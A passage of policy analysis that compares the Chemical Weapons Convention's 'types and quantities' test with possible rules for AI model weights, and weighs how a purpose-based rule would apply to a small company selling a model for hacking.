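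The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts toxic chemicals only if their "types and quantities" are consistent with a permitted purpose. This objective check reduces the burden of proof, because a government that claims to be testing gas masks can justify a few grams of sarin but not several tonnes. Model weights have no comparable quantity, since one copy can serve a school or an army. The nearest equivalent is probably how much computing power a customer uses and what it asks the model to do. A cloud company may be able to see this, but no outsider can when the model runs on the customer's own machines.

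A purpose rule is the most likely of these designs to reach the ten-person company, because the company's size and training compute would be irrelevant. Prosecutors would look at its advertisements, its customers and the examples it chose for training. If it had promised buyers access to other people's bank accounts, the case would be easy. If it had sold the model as a penetration-testing tool and asked buyers few questions, prosecutors would have to show what it knew about them. The original developer would have no duty under such a rule, because it published a general model with no forbidden purpose.
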